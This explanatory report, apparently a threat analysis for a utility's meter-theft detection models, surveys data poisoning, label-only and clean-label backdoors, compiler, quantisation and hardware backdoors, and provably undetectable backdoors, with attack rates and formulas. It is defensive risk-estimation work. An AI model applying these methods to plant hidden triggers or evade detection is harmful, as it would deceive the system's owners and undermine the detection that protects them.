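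These percentages reveal little about poisoning. Verizon studied breaches of data, and an inspector who mislabels a house doesn't expose any.

Workplace fraud is a closer comparison for a bribed inspector. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) bases its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Of these, 45% involved corruption, such as bribes and kickbacks, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. The trade magazine Professional Security reports that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and that 43% came to light through tips, more than half of them from employees. A utility that retrains its model monthly could therefore train it a dozen times on a fraudulent employee's data before finding out.

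The ACFE's figures can't show how likely a dishonest employee is to be caught, because its sample contains only the frauds that somebody discovered.

There is much less evidence about insiders who poison IoT models. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, and none involves both an insider and an IoT model. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which members of the public taught to behave badly in 2016, and another is a research study on drug doses. Insiders have sabotaged other kinds of models. For example, an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance interfered with model training in 2024.

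One explanation for the lack of known IoT cases is that such attacks are rare. An insider who wants to lower someone's electricity bill can alter the meter, which is simpler than working out how to mislead a model and lowers the bill sooner.

Insider attacks may also go undetected. The Maltese press reported allegations of meter tampering in 2012, well before the government announced its findings, and the Brazilian investigators needed a thief's wiring mistake to discover the theft. A false label leaves even less physical evidence than a rigged meter.

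Organisations may also keep quiet about the attacks they discover. Robert Former, a security engineer at the meter manufacturer Itron, told KrebsOnSecurity that when such incidents happen, "the first reaction is to cover it up". Even a company that reports a case may describe it as bribery without checking how the false records affected its model.

Insiders probably rarely poison IoT models deliberately, because ordinary fraud is much easier. Accidental poisoning by people committing ordinary fraud is probably more common, because it only requires a utility to train a model on false readings or labels that it has not yet detected. The utility should plan for both, but it has better evidence of fraud than of deliberate poisoning.

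### Would a bribe be worth it?

The utility can estimate when bribes would be profitable, although it can't look up the chance that an inspector will take them. The following figures are all assumptions, some guided by real cases.

| Assumed quantity | Value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe per household | $1,000 | $300 to $1,000 for a residential meter in Puerto Rico |
| Households cleared in a year | 20 | None |
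| Pay lost if caught | $150,000 | None; three years without a salary of $50,000 |
| Fine if caught | $10,000 | €10,000 for one technician in Malta |

The inspector would earn $20,000 a year in bribes and lose $160,000 if caught. They would break even at a 12.5% annual chance of getting caught, which is $20,000 divided by $160,000. On average, they would gain $12,000 a year at a 5% chance and lose $20,000 a year at a 25% chance.

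Insiders who are caught don't always face the full consequences. According to Professional Security, employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in the ACFE's study and victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. If the inspector had a 68% chance of losing the pay and a 54% chance of the fine, the average cost would fall to $107,400 and the break-even point would rise to about 19%.

However, the calculation leaves out prison. The technician who paid the €10,000 fine, and who had made an average of €1,200 per meter, was also sentenced to 30 months in prison (Camilleri, 2015, *Former Enemalta technician jailed for thirty months for installing rigged smart meters*).

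Malta's sentences for meter tampering didn't rise in proportion to the number of meters. The Malta Independent (2014) reported a two-year sentence for a technician who admitted tampering with about 250 meters. A fitter who installed ten also got two years, according to MaltaToday's *Second Enemalta employee jailed over bribery*. If the penalty stays the same, an inspector who takes twice as many bribes doubles the break-even point from 12.5% to 25%. This gives someone who has already taken a few bribes a reason to take more. But each new customer is a possible witness, and several of Enemalta's customers testified in exchange for pardons.

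The utility can raise the chance of catching the inspector by sending a different inspector to some of the cleared houses. If it revisits one in 50 at random, it has a 33% chance of revisiting at least one of the 20 guilty households in a year. If the second inspector is honest and can still find the theft, this is also the chance of catching the first inspector, and it is well above both break-even points. Revisits would do less to deter an inspector acting under threat, because refusing may seem more dangerous than getting caught.

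## Estimating what a person who can change training data can do

A bribed inspector who clears 20 guilty households in a year falsifies about 100 training labels. The damage might be limited to those households, or the model might learn to miss similar thefts across the whole network. To estimate which is more likely, a defender needs to know how a given number of false records would affect the model, and how much the insider's choice of records matters.

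### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually describe poisoning as a search for the most harmful change that the attacker is able to make. Suppose the clean training set *D* contains *n* records and the attacker can alter at most a fraction *ε* of them, which produces a poisoned set *D*′. The learning algorithm *H* then trains a model on *D*′. The attacker wants this model to do as badly as possible on a set *V* of cases they care about:

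maximise *L*(*H*(*D*′), *V*), where *D*′ differs from *D* in at most *εn* records

*L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For an engineer with a grievance, *V* might be every household, while for the bribed inspector it is the 20 households that paid.

The problem is hard because the attacker affects the model indirectly, by changing the data it is trained on. To evaluate one possible change, the attacker has to train a model on the changed data. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose just ten records from 1,000,000, so published attacks rely on shortcuts, many of which require knowledge of the model or the data.

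An attacker who wants to stay hidden must also keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), an attacker planting a backdoor chooses the labels that maximise PTA + *λ*CTA. PTA is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class, and CTA is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about CTA.

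A defender can read the fraction *ε* from the list of who has access to what. For an inspector, who can change only labels, *ε* is 10%. But it can be misleading when one class is rare.

### Ten false labels in a thousand

A very simple theft detector could calculate how far each household's consumption has fallen and flag any fall above a threshold midway between the average for honest customers and the average for thieves. In this example, 980 of the 1,000 training records are from honest customers, with an average fall of 0%. The other 20 are thefts, ten with a fall of 80% and ten with a fall of 40%. The thieves' average is 60%, so the threshold is 30% and the detector catches both kinds of theft.

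The following table shows what happens if someone changes ten records.

| Change to ten records | Honest average | Theft average | Threshold | Thefts with a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 30% | Caught |
| Relabel the ten 40% thefts as honest | 0.4% | 80% | 40.2% | Missed |
| Relabel five thefts of each kind as honest | 0.6% | 60% | 30.3% | Caught |
| Relabel the ten 80% thefts as honest | 0.8% | 40% | 20.4% | Caught |
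| Relabel ten typical honest records as thefts | 0% | 40% | 20% | Caught |
| Alter the readings of the ten 40% thefts to show a 100% fall | 0% | 90% | 45% | Missed |

Relabelling all the 40% thefts hides every future theft of that size. It changes only 1% of the data, but half the theft records. Relabelling nine of the 40% thefts would not be enough, because the threshold would reach only 38.4%.

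Random label flipping is much less useful to a thief. Ten records chosen at random would nearly all be honest, because 98% of the data is. Relabelling them as thefts lowers the threshold to about 20%, which makes the detector stricter, so it would accuse more honest customers, such as those who went on holiday. This might suit someone who wants the utility to abandon the model.

At the utility's full scale, one inspector has little influence over this detector. If the 20,000 thefts were split evenly between the two kinds, each inspector would handle about 1,000 of the 40% thefts. Relabelling all 1,000 would move the threshold from 30% to 30.5%, because the other nine inspectors' labels still count towards the average. The bribed inspector's 100 false labels would move it to about 30.05%.

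Real models are more flexible than a single threshold. A decision tree or a neural network can learn a separate rule for a small group of similar records. If one inspector labels most of the records in such a group, such as the bakeries in one district, that inspector's false labels could determine how the model classifies the group.

### Label flipping in tests on IoT data

Experiments on IoT traffic confirm that it matters which labels an attacker flips. In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to recognise network attacks. They flipped the labels of the records farthest from the dividing line. In one version of the model, accuracy fell from 99% to 95% with 5% of labels flipped, 89% with 10% and 48% with 50%.

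Abrishami and colleagues also flipped the labels of one category of attack at a time. The more labels they flipped in a category, the more attacks of that category the model missed. An inspector who wanted to protect one method of theft would therefore mislabel examples of that method. But the researchers used a trained model to choose which records to flip, so their attacker needs access to the model or a good copy of it.

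The type of model matters too. In April, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four classifiers on three sets of IoT traffic, each with more than a million records. They poisoned the training data in four ways:

- flipping labels
- injecting extreme or noisy values
- adding artificial outliers
- altering malicious records to resemble harmless ones

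Label flipping did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary between classes, and a deep neural network lost the most accuracy. Two tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, lost less. In a random forest, for example, each tree is trained on a different sample of the data and the trees' predictions are combined, so a few false labels may affect only some of the trees.

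The 40% figure is hard to apply to a particular insider because Wulnye and colleagues do not say how many labels they flipped or what access their attacker has. Any accuracy test against reliable labels would also reveal a loss this large.

Another study, *Online AutoML*, suggests that tree ensembles are not always robust. It tested five tree-based models that update continuously as new IoT traffic arrives. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, one ensemble's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%. The accuracy of a third, a random forest adapted to continuous data, fell only from 94% to 84%.

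Two single-tree models in the study had an accuracy of 94.2% both before and after the attack, the same as a model that always predicts the more common class. Such a model has learned nothing that false labels could damage, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the two models can resist the attack.

*Online AutoML* also added random noise to the data without changing any labels. With noise in 40% of the records, one model's accuracy fell from 89% to 61%, but another's rose from 94% to 98%. The authors left repeated runs to future work, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

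The study's attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the changes are random, but must alter a great deal of data. The study treats altering 40% of the labels as a mild attack, but no inspector at the utility could do it alone. Four of the ten would have to falsify every label they recorded.

### Searching for the most damaging record

Someone who controls both a record's contents and its label can do more damage with each record. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, developed a method of finding a harmful record. The attacker starts with a copy of a real example and gives it the wrong label. They then calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the example would most increase the model's errors on a separate set of data. The attacker moves the example a short step in that direction:

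*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *tu*

Here *u* is the direction and *t* is the length of the step. The attacker updates the model and repeats the process until the errors stop increasing. The method finds a very harmful record, but not necessarily the worst possible one.

Biggio and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on models that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they illustrate, adding a single crafted image to the training data raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The original image with only its label changed did far less harm.

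These models learned from 100 images, so one image was about 1% of the data. The experiment does not show that one record in a million could have a similar effect. The attacker also has to know the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. An engineer at the utility could realistically know both the algorithm and the data. An inspector could not use the method because they cannot change readings.

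### Why backdoors need so few records

A backdoor can work with far fewer records than a general attack. Suppose several thieves' records contain the same unusual dip in consumption and are all labelled "honest". If almost no other records contain the dip, nothing in the training data contradicts the rule that the dip indicates honesty, and the model can learn that rule without changing how it classifies anyone else. By contrast, an insider who wants to move a general threshold has to outweigh all the correct records.

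In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies network flows. A flow summarizes the traffic in one connection, with features such as its duration and the time between packets. The trigger was an altered value in one or two of these features, and it was meant to make the model classify an attack as harmless.

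They report that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough, which is 10 flows in every million. Their more detailed results for brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords, show that this is close to the minimum:

| Share of training data poisoned | Flows per million | Attacks with the trigger that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
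| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |

Timing features, such as the total time between packets, made the best triggers, while packet rates generally required more poisoned data. Spelter and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a feature affects how well it works as a trigger, but they did not test why. One plausible explanation is that ordinary flows seldom have the chosen timing value, so few correct records contradict the false ones. Packet rates may vary more in ordinary traffic, which would make any particular rate less distinctive. Poisoning two packet rates together worked almost every time, even at the lowest levels tested, which fits this explanation because a combination of two values is rarer than either value alone.

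Spelter and colleagues altered individual features directly, which few intruders could do in a real system. But their attacker has only limited control over the training data and no direct access to the model's internals. Write access can therefore matter more than knowledge of the model, and a defender who restricts only the people with that knowledge would overlook those best placed to carry out this attack.

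### Backdoors made only of labels

An inspector cannot put a trigger into a meter's readings. However, Jha and colleagues showed that someone who can change only labels can still plant a backdoor in image classifiers. Many researchers had assumed this was impossible because the model would never see the trigger during training.

The attacker first trains a private model with an ordinary backdoor and records how its parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a model trained on unaltered images change in nearly the same way. In one test, flipping 1,000 of 50,000 labels (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate of 99.4% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Flipping the labels of images that already resembled the trigger was simpler but worked less well.

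Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack in October with 3% of the labels flipped. It succeeded 99.7% of the time when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, but only 32.4% of the time, in a single run, when the trigger was a small patch. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% for the patch. The method is effective, but its success rate with one trigger may not apply to others.

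The attack would be difficult for one of the utility's inspectors. Dey and Islam assume that the attacker knows the trigger, can train models on the images and can choose which of the 50,000 labels to flip. Jha and colleagues found that the attack also works when the attacker knows less about the data and the model, but it still requires considerable expertise.

Flipping 2% of the utility's labels would also attract attention. That is 20,000 labels, a fifth of those that one inspector records. Only about 2,000 of that inspector's records are thefts, so the inspector would have to report at least 18,000 honest records as thefts. The total number of recorded thefts would rise from 20,000 to at least 36,000.

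Hershkovitz seems to overlook this difference between labels and people when citing Jha and colleagues to warn that 3% to 5% of annotators, working together, could systematically alter a model. The attacker in that study picks the most useful labels from the whole training set, whereas annotators can usually change only the records assigned to them.

### Attackers who cannot choose the labels

Technicians and customers are limited to clean-label poisoning. The last row of the threshold table gives an example. If a technician makes the ten meters with 40% falls record no consumption, inspectors will still correctly label those households as thieves. But the thieves' average rises to 90% and the threshold to 45%, so other thefts with a 40% fall go undetected.

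A backdoor is harder to plant when every label is correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the ordinary method is ineffective under this constraint. If a poisoned record already fits its label, the model can classify it without the trigger and is unlikely to learn the trigger. The attacker therefore has to make the poisoned records difficult to classify without it.

A clean-label attack can also target one particular case without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, created images that look ordinary to a person but that the model represents internally as something else. Their attacker takes an image *b* from one class and a target *t* from another, then looks for an image *x* that minimises

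‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

The function *f* gives the model's internal representation of an image. The first term brings *x* close to the target in that representation, and the second keeps *x* looking like *b*, so a person gives it the same label as *b*. The parameter *β* sets the balance between the two terms. When the model learns that label for *x*, it may also apply the label to the target.

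One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials with a model that distinguished dogs from fish. But in those trials Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so the model could fit every example exactly. When they retrained a whole network, they used about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

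The attacker in these experiments knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Needing to know the model would exclude the utility's technicians. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the method to models that the attacker does not know. A technician might therefore be able to carry out the attack without access to the theft model, but would still need the skill to build a substitute.

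An outsider may be able to do the same if an organisation trains its model on data from the public. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can add traffic to a network but cannot remove any, edit existing records or choose labels. The attacker has a small sample of labelled data similar to the victim's, and can query the victim's model to learn which features matter most or estimate this from a model of their own. Severi and colleagues planted effective backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.1% of the training data.

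That share is 100 times the smallest one that Spelter and colleagues highlight. The two studies used different data and models, so the difference does not measure the value of insider access. Severi and colleagues also required every trigger to match traffic that could really exist.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) examines systems that collect new Windows files, label them automatically and retrain a malware detector on them. The attacker is an outsider who lacks the defender's private data but uses similar features and trains a substitute model on public files. The attacker adds harmless-looking material to malicious programs, submits them and depends on the system to mislabel them as benign.

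When poisoned files with false labels made up 2.85% of the data, the detector's recall (the share of malicious files it caught) fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. When the same kind of files had correct labels, performance remained stable. The experiment imposed the false labels, so it measures the damage once labelling has failed, but not how often an outsider could cause that failure, which an inspector can cause simply by recording the wrong label.

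The results also resemble the threshold example. The poisoned detector scored malicious files above benign ones almost as well as before, but the score needed to raise an alarm rose from 0.60 to 0.79, which probably explains most of the missed files. False alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, so a defender who watched only false alarms might have thought the detector had improved.

### Estimates for the utility

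The utility can now compare these results with what each person is able to change. Its 1,000,000 records include five from each meter.

| Person | What they can change | Records within reach | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Readings | 5 | 0.0005% |
| Technician | Readings | 20,000 | 2% |
| Inspector | Labels | 100,000 | 10% |
| Engineer | Readings, features and labels | 1,000,000 | 100% |

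If the rate of 0.001% applied to the theft model, ten records would be enough for a backdoor that sometimes works. Ten records come from only two meters and make up 0.01% of one inspector's labels. An inspector could not create the trigger alone, but two paying customers could produce the same unusual pattern while stealing, and the inspector could label their records "honest". None of them would need to know how the model works, but the pattern would have to affect a feature that the model uses. For example, a dip at a particular hour would disappear if the engineers calculated only monthly averages.

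A technician working alone cannot choose labels, so the study by Severi and colleagues is a closer comparison. Its rate of 0.1% would be 1,000 records, which is the number from 200 of the 4,000 meters that the technician services. One customer has only five records, far fewer than the 1,000 needed at that rate.

These estimates could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Spelter and colleagues measured their rate on one network traffic dataset, with one type of neural network. Electricity use data has different features, and real households may produce the trigger by accident, which would weaken the backdoor.

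The percentage may also be the wrong measure. According to Hershkovitz, research on large models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, and that a few hundred can be enough. If that is also true of smaller models, the utility could not protect itself by collecting more clean records. It also could not assume that ten poisoned records would be enough for an attack, because 0.001% of a training set of 10 million flows is 100 flows.

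The utility can get a better estimate from its own data. Its engineers could add a trigger to 10, 100 and then 1,000 records in an isolated copy of the training set, train a test model on each version, and count how many theft records containing the trigger each model misses.

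## Estimating what access to training code and finished models makes possible

An engineer at the utility could plant a backdoor without altering any training records, because they control the program that turns the records into a model. A contractor who trains models for clients has the same control. Suppliers of software libraries, compilers and chips each control a smaller part of the process.

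The theft model runs on the utility's servers. Suppose the utility also installs a small model in every meter to spot tampering as it happens. That model passes through every step below on its way from code to device.

| Step | What someone could change | Trace | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script and loss function | What the model learns to do | The edited code; longer training | Open-source code that the script imports |
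| Order of training examples | Which examples the model sees together, and when | None in the data; only a log of the order would show it | Breaking into the storage or data-loading software |
| Random numbers used in training | Hidden structure in the model | Possibly none | Tampering with the software that generates them |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | The model's behaviour, directly | The file differs from the one that training produced | Publishing a model that the utility downloads |
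| Conversion for a small device | Behaviour that appears only after conversion | The two versions disagree on inputs with the trigger | Supplying a tampered compiler or a specially prepared model |
| Signing | Which files the meters accept | An entry in the signing log, if there is one | Stealing the signing key |
| Over-the-air update | Which meters receive which model | Meters report different versions | Breaking into the update server |
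| Chip | The weights as the chip reads them | A slightly larger circuit | Access to the chip's design or factory |

A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't verify what the model does, so the meters would accept a backdoored model signed by an authorised engineer. Someone who controls the update server but lacks the key can't alter the model unnoticed, though they may be able to withhold a new version from selected meters.

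### Changing how the model learns

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, added a second goal to the loss that a model learns to reduce:

loss = *α*₀ × (loss on the real task) + *α*₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

The attack code copies some examples during training, adds the trigger to the copies and trains the model to give the attacker's answer for them. It automatically sets the weights *α*₀ and *α*₁ to balance this goal against accuracy on normal examples. The altered copies exist only in memory, so the stored data is unchanged. An image classifier trained this way was 65.3% accurate, the same as a normal one, and gave the attacker's answer for 99% of images with the trigger.

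The attacker in this experiment never sees the training data or the finished model, so an outsider could try the same attack by contributing to open-source code that the utility uses. Attackers have already reached such code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites a malicious component that someone added to PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

The best evidence of this attack is the code itself, but a reviewer has to read it closely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The extra calculations also use time and memory, but a defender can recognize the increase only by knowing how much training normally uses. The utility could measure this because it trains every month on a similar amount of data.

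Someone can also influence training without changing the script or the data. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples and adjust their weights after each one. After a pass through all the batches, the weights *θ* are approximately

*θ*(end) ≈ *θ*(start) − *η* Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + *η*² Σⱼ Σₖ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ, where batch *k* comes before batch *j*

Here *η* is the step size, *g*ⱼ is the gradient for batch *j*, and *H*ⱼ describes how that gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches, but the second depends on which batches came earlier. Training programs normally shuffle the data so that no particular order dominates.

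*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes planting backdoors by choosing genuine, correctly labelled images whose combined effect on the model resembled that of poisoned ones. The best trigger worked on 91% of images when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they could not, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. A different trigger never exceeded 34%, so the method is much less dependable than poisoning.

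Disruption was easier, as one badly ordered pass through the data reduced accuracy for more than 90 later passes. The most harmful order put examples of only one class in each batch, which an engineer might do accidentally by sorting the data into thefts and honest records.

Shumailov and colleagues note that the code for this attack could sit in the operating system, the disk or the storage software. Whoever runs the utility's storage could therefore carry it out without permission to edit the training script. The attack would not work on a model that learns from all its data at once, such as an ordinary random forest.

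### Changing the finished model

Someone who can edit the weights doesn't need to influence training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, made small changes to finished image classifiers and disguised them with random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A fall of 8.5 points could reveal the attack. Comparing the file with the original could also reveal it, but a client who downloads the model from a public repository has no original.

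Other models are harmless until someone converts them for a small device. One such conversion, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits, often eight instead of 32, and the rounding changes the weights slightly. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* describes a 2021 attack in which the trigger had no effect on the full-precision model but worked almost every time after conversion with TensorFlow Lite, a standard tool for phones and IoT devices. In January 2026, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* replicated a similar attack, with a success rate above 90% at eight bits.

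A compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular processor, can have the same effect. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with ordinary, unmodified compilers. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time, and because computers round their results, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). On normal models, Chen and colleagues measured differences of about a millionth or less. They then built models that amplify these differences. Four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with these models before compilation, but after compilation the trigger worked every time. Testing only the original model would miss both kinds of attack, even if the engineer who converts it is honest.

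Clifford and colleagues instead altered the compiler so that it turns a clean model into a backdoored program. Their trigger also worked every time and left the model's other answers unchanged. Finding their image trigger by chance would be as hard as correctly guessing 300 coin tosses in a row, so testing the compiled model wouldn't help find it. A defender would have to inspect the compiled code or know that the compiler came from a trustworthy source.

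A correct program can still give wrong answers if the chip running it has been tampered with. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a circuit to a commercial machine-learning chip design. The circuit replaced 30 weights (0.069% of the total) as the chip read them, which made a traffic-sign model classify stop signs bearing a trigger pattern as right-of-way signs. It made the chip's circuitry only 0.24% larger. Cryptographic checks on the model would not detect the attack, because the stored file never changes.

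This attack requires access at two times. Someone has to alter the chip before or during manufacture. Later, someone has to copy the model from a working device and load the 30 replacement weights, either in a workshop or through an over-the-air update. At the utility, a chip supplier and a technician would together have the necessary access. Warnecke and colleagues consider the attack realistic for governments and multinational corporations.

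### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detectors often fail against new backdoors, and building better ones cannot always solve this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient detector can exist. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company then secretly sells applicants small changes to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval.

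Their dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key. For any input *x*, the key gives a similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result:

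| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Submit inputs and see the answers | Read all the weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard; for the second kind of network, a problem about hidden groups in random graphs |
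| What the trainer changes | Adds a signature checker to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one input with and without it |

In the black-box version, the model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer. A tester without the signing key has almost no chance of producing a valid signature, but someone who reads the code may notice the signature checker, because the trainer makes no attempt to hide it.

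The main white-box version uses random Fourier features. The model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer picks the vectors *g*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest trainer picks vectors that look random, but their product with the secret key *k* is always close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding *k* to an input therefore moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems that support much of modern cryptography.

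The white-box proof covers networks whose first layer stays random, but training adjusts every layer of most neural networks, so the theorem does not show that ordinary models can hide backdoors this well. Goldwasser and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and left open whether the backdoor would survive training of every layer. The black-box proof covers any classifier, but it assumes the defender can only query the model, whereas the utility can also inspect its model's internals.

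The theorem also does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is sometimes possible, depending on how the correct answers vary with the inputs.

Later researchers extended the white-box result to more models, under certain conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training procedure, as long as the trainer then obfuscates the model (scrambles its program without changing its answers), but this method is far from practical. Choudhary and colleagues proved that their edits to image classifiers are undetectable, but they compared the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, so the proof doesn't cover a defender who kept the original file.

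Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting this backdoor if the first layer strongly compresses the input. But the backdoor has a different effect, in that the key lets its owner find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. An attacker without the key can efficiently find more powerful deceptive inputs than the key provides.

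Planting such a backdoor doesn't require special tools. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) built the lattice-based version with two ordinary scientific software libraries. Statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. The tests are weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, since a better test might have found a difference, but the implementation suggests that an engineer could build such a backdoor. The black-box version takes more computation to run. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that checking signatures added considerable computation to an image classifier.

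An inspector could not plant a backdoor with this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that nobody can do so through training labels alone. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can use the same procedure to learn the trigger. An engineer who controls the weights or the random numbers can avoid this limit. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples with the trigger, and a utility that doesn't suspect a backdoor would have none.

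### The ByteDance case

The best-known allegation of an insider attack on training code involves disruption rather than a hidden backdoor. Fortune (2024) reported in October that ByteDance had confirmed firing an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training. Posts on Chinese social media had described someone injecting code and altering parameters on a group of the company's computers.

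ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company alleged that he had tampered with the code of a training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). It dismissed him in August. ByteDance said the interference had affected a research project but not its official projects or other business.

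A Beijing court accepted the case on November 25, 2024, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. No ruling appears to be public. In a separate article, Yicai Global reported that the former intern had repeatedly denied the accusation and blamed another intern.

According to Insurance Journal (2024), the project involved a large language model, not an IoT system. If the allegation is true, the case shows that a junior employee with a grievance can disrupt training for weeks.

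### Copying a model from a device

An outsider may be able to learn what an engineer knows by taking a model from a device. If nothing protects the model file, the simplest way is to read it from the device's memory. Encrypting the memory may not be enough, since *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a neural network's structure and weights from the pattern in which a chip accesses fully encrypted memory.

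This is a side-channel attack, which uses information that leaks from a computer as it works, such as timing or power consumption. *TrEEStealer* (2026) applies this to decision trees inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor designed to keep their contents private even from whoever runs the computer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that the success of software attacks of this kind depends on the model and how its owner deploys it.

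If all 200,000 meters contained the same model, anyone with one meter could copy it. A customer has a meter at home, and an outsider could steal one or buy a discarded one. Either could then learn the weights and test as many altered readings as they liked without the utility noticing. They would know nearly as much about the model as an engineer does, except for its training data. They could learn nothing about the theft-detection model from a meter that only sends readings to a server.

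The outsider would still lack an engineer's permissions, so they couldn't edit the training code or sign a new model. They could work out which readings would fool the model, but would need access to a connected meter to submit them. Their copy would become outdated when the utility retrained the model, unless they could extract the new version from a meter that still received updates.

### What the four engineers could do

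Because the utility retrains monthly, a model file that one of its four engineers edited would normally stay in use for about a month. An edit to the training code would affect every new model until someone removed it.

Suppose an engineer hides 20 guilty households, as the bribed inspector did. Even if the utility had the correct labels for all 100 of their records, missing those records would reduce the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and the share of thefts it catches by 0.5 points.

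The engineer wouldn't need an inspector to falsify any labels, but the 20 customers would have to produce the trigger in their readings. More simply, the engineer could add a line of code that deletes their addresses from the list of suspected thefts. This requires no trigger or expertise in machine learning, but a colleague who read the code would recognise it more easily than a change to the loss function.

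An engineer who wanted a provably undetectable backdoor would need a type of model that the white-box proofs cover, and they don't cover decision trees, which the utility might use. But engineers often choose the model, and one of them could recommend random Fourier features and give an innocent reason, such as speed.

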